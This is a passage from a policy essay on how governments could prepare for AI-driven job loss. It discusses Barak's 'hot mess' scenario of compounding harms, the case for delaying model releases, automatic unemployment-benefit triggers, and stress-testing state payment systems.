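6. One side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

Barak uses this scenario to show how a response to one danger can worsen another. Some dangers call for more control, such as limiting the best models to trusted users, while others, especially the concentration of power, call for wider distribution of AI. In the scenario, the government restricts access to prevent another attack, and the secrecy that follows helps cause a war. He therefore wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For example, he would let models refuse questions about biological weapons, but mainly to allow time to develop better defences. His employer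 sells access to AI, so it has an interest in wide distribution.

The "hot mess" is hard to test as a prediction because Barak defines it partly as a catch-all for bad outcomes with no single cause. That makes it more likely than any specific scenario, almost by definition. Voters turned against data centres within months of his essay, but that is much less serious than a war.

His more useful point is that harms society can manage one at a time may become unmanageable together. Suppose a government faces four problems and has an independent 90% chance of handling each. It handles all four about 66% of the time. If the problems arrive together and compete for the same officials, money and legislative time, so that each chance falls to 70%, it handles all four only 24% of the time.

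One harm can also weaken the defence against another. In 2020, criminal gangs flooded the states with false benefit claims just when millions of people needed help. If AI caused mass layoffs, criminals could use it to invent more convincing claimants, and a state might again have to suspend all payments. Fraud and job loss are harder to manage together than separately, because tighter checks against fraud delay benefits.

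But some preparations help with several problems at once. A reliable payment system, protected by better identity checks, is useful whether people lose their jobs to AI, a pandemic or a financial crisis. The possibility of combined harms is therefore a reason to spend on general capacity before specialised programmes. It is also a reason to doubt any assessment that considers each risk separately, including the earlier comparison of five harms.

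### Is slow government a reason to delay access?

Supporters of restrictions could use this to argue for delay. If governments need years to prepare, it seems reckless to release more capable models before governments are ready.

Governments have often wasted the time they had, which weakens this argument. National commissions recommended repairs to unemployment insurance in 1980 and 1996, and Evermore writes that Congress still hasn't made most of them. Aid to towns hurt by imports stayed small for years after the damage was clear. Barak makes a similar point about pausing AI. Societies reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he thinks AI may be more like climate change: "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". If so, a pause won't automatically lead anyone to prepare.

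Delaying a model's release also delays evidence about job loss that might persuade a legislature to act, because economists can measure the model's effect on hiring only after companies start using it. Tests on unreleased models can show which tasks are at risk, but not how employers will respond.

Still, a delay can help where preparation is already under way. If a state is six months from finishing a new payment system, a six-month delay could allow it to pay benefits promptly and avoid another backlog. The same delay would cover only an eighth of the wait in a state that is four years from finishing. A legislature that wants to use a delay for preparation should fund that work in the same law and set deadlines for it. Otherwise, the states will probably be no better prepared when the restriction ends than they were at the start.

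### Policies that need less speed

A government can avoid some of these delays by making decisions in advance. With an automatic trigger, legislators agree in ordinary times that a benefit will start when an indicator crosses a set level. If unemployment rose from 4.0% by 0.2 points a month, it would meet the half-point trigger in the 2025 unemployment bill in the fourth month, and officials could start the extra benefits in the fifth, when they had the figures. Congress acted faster than that in 2020, so triggers are most valuable when a shock is less obvious and legislators are still arguing about its cause.

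Whom a trigger helps depends on the indicator it uses. Wyden's 8.5% step would not help graduates who can't find a first job while overall unemployment stays low. A jobseeker's allowance for these graduates could start when employment among people in their early twenties falls by a set amount in the occupations most exposed to AI. That indicator might give false alarms, but even then the money would go to people without work.

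Legislators also need a rule for when the benefits stop. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020 because the law set that date, although unemployment was still above 10%. A rule that reduced the payment in steps as unemployment fell would have avoided both the sudden loss and the months of bargaining that followed. States could still withdraw from an automatic programme, as Montana and then other Republican-led states did when they left the pandemic programmes early in 2021. To prevent this, a federal law would have to require states to take part or let the federal government pay people directly.

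Drafting a law in advance can save weeks, but only if the draft suits the crisis. In 2020, Congress based its benefit for self-employed people on an existing programme for natural disasters. States could copy that programme, but some of its rules fitted badly. Claimants had to be out of work because of COVID-19, and several states asked for the reason only on the first application. In the autumn, the Labor Department told them they needed a reason for every week. States had to contact everyone who had claimed that year, and they treated those who didn't reply as overpaid, even people who had never received the notice. A benefit that required workers to prove every week that they had lost their job because of AI could fail in the same way. Officials could find such problems earlier by testing the draft rules and forms on a few hundred volunteers.

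Payment systems need a similar test under pressure. A state could send its system simulated claims at ten times the normal volume and hire specialists to test it with fraudulent ones. It could then pay a small real bonus to a random group of claimants and count the days until the money arrived. New software needs testing too. According to Niedzwiadek (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden have warned that botched upgrades by private contractors may be keeping displaced workers from their benefits. A state should therefore keep its old system running until the new one has passed these tests.
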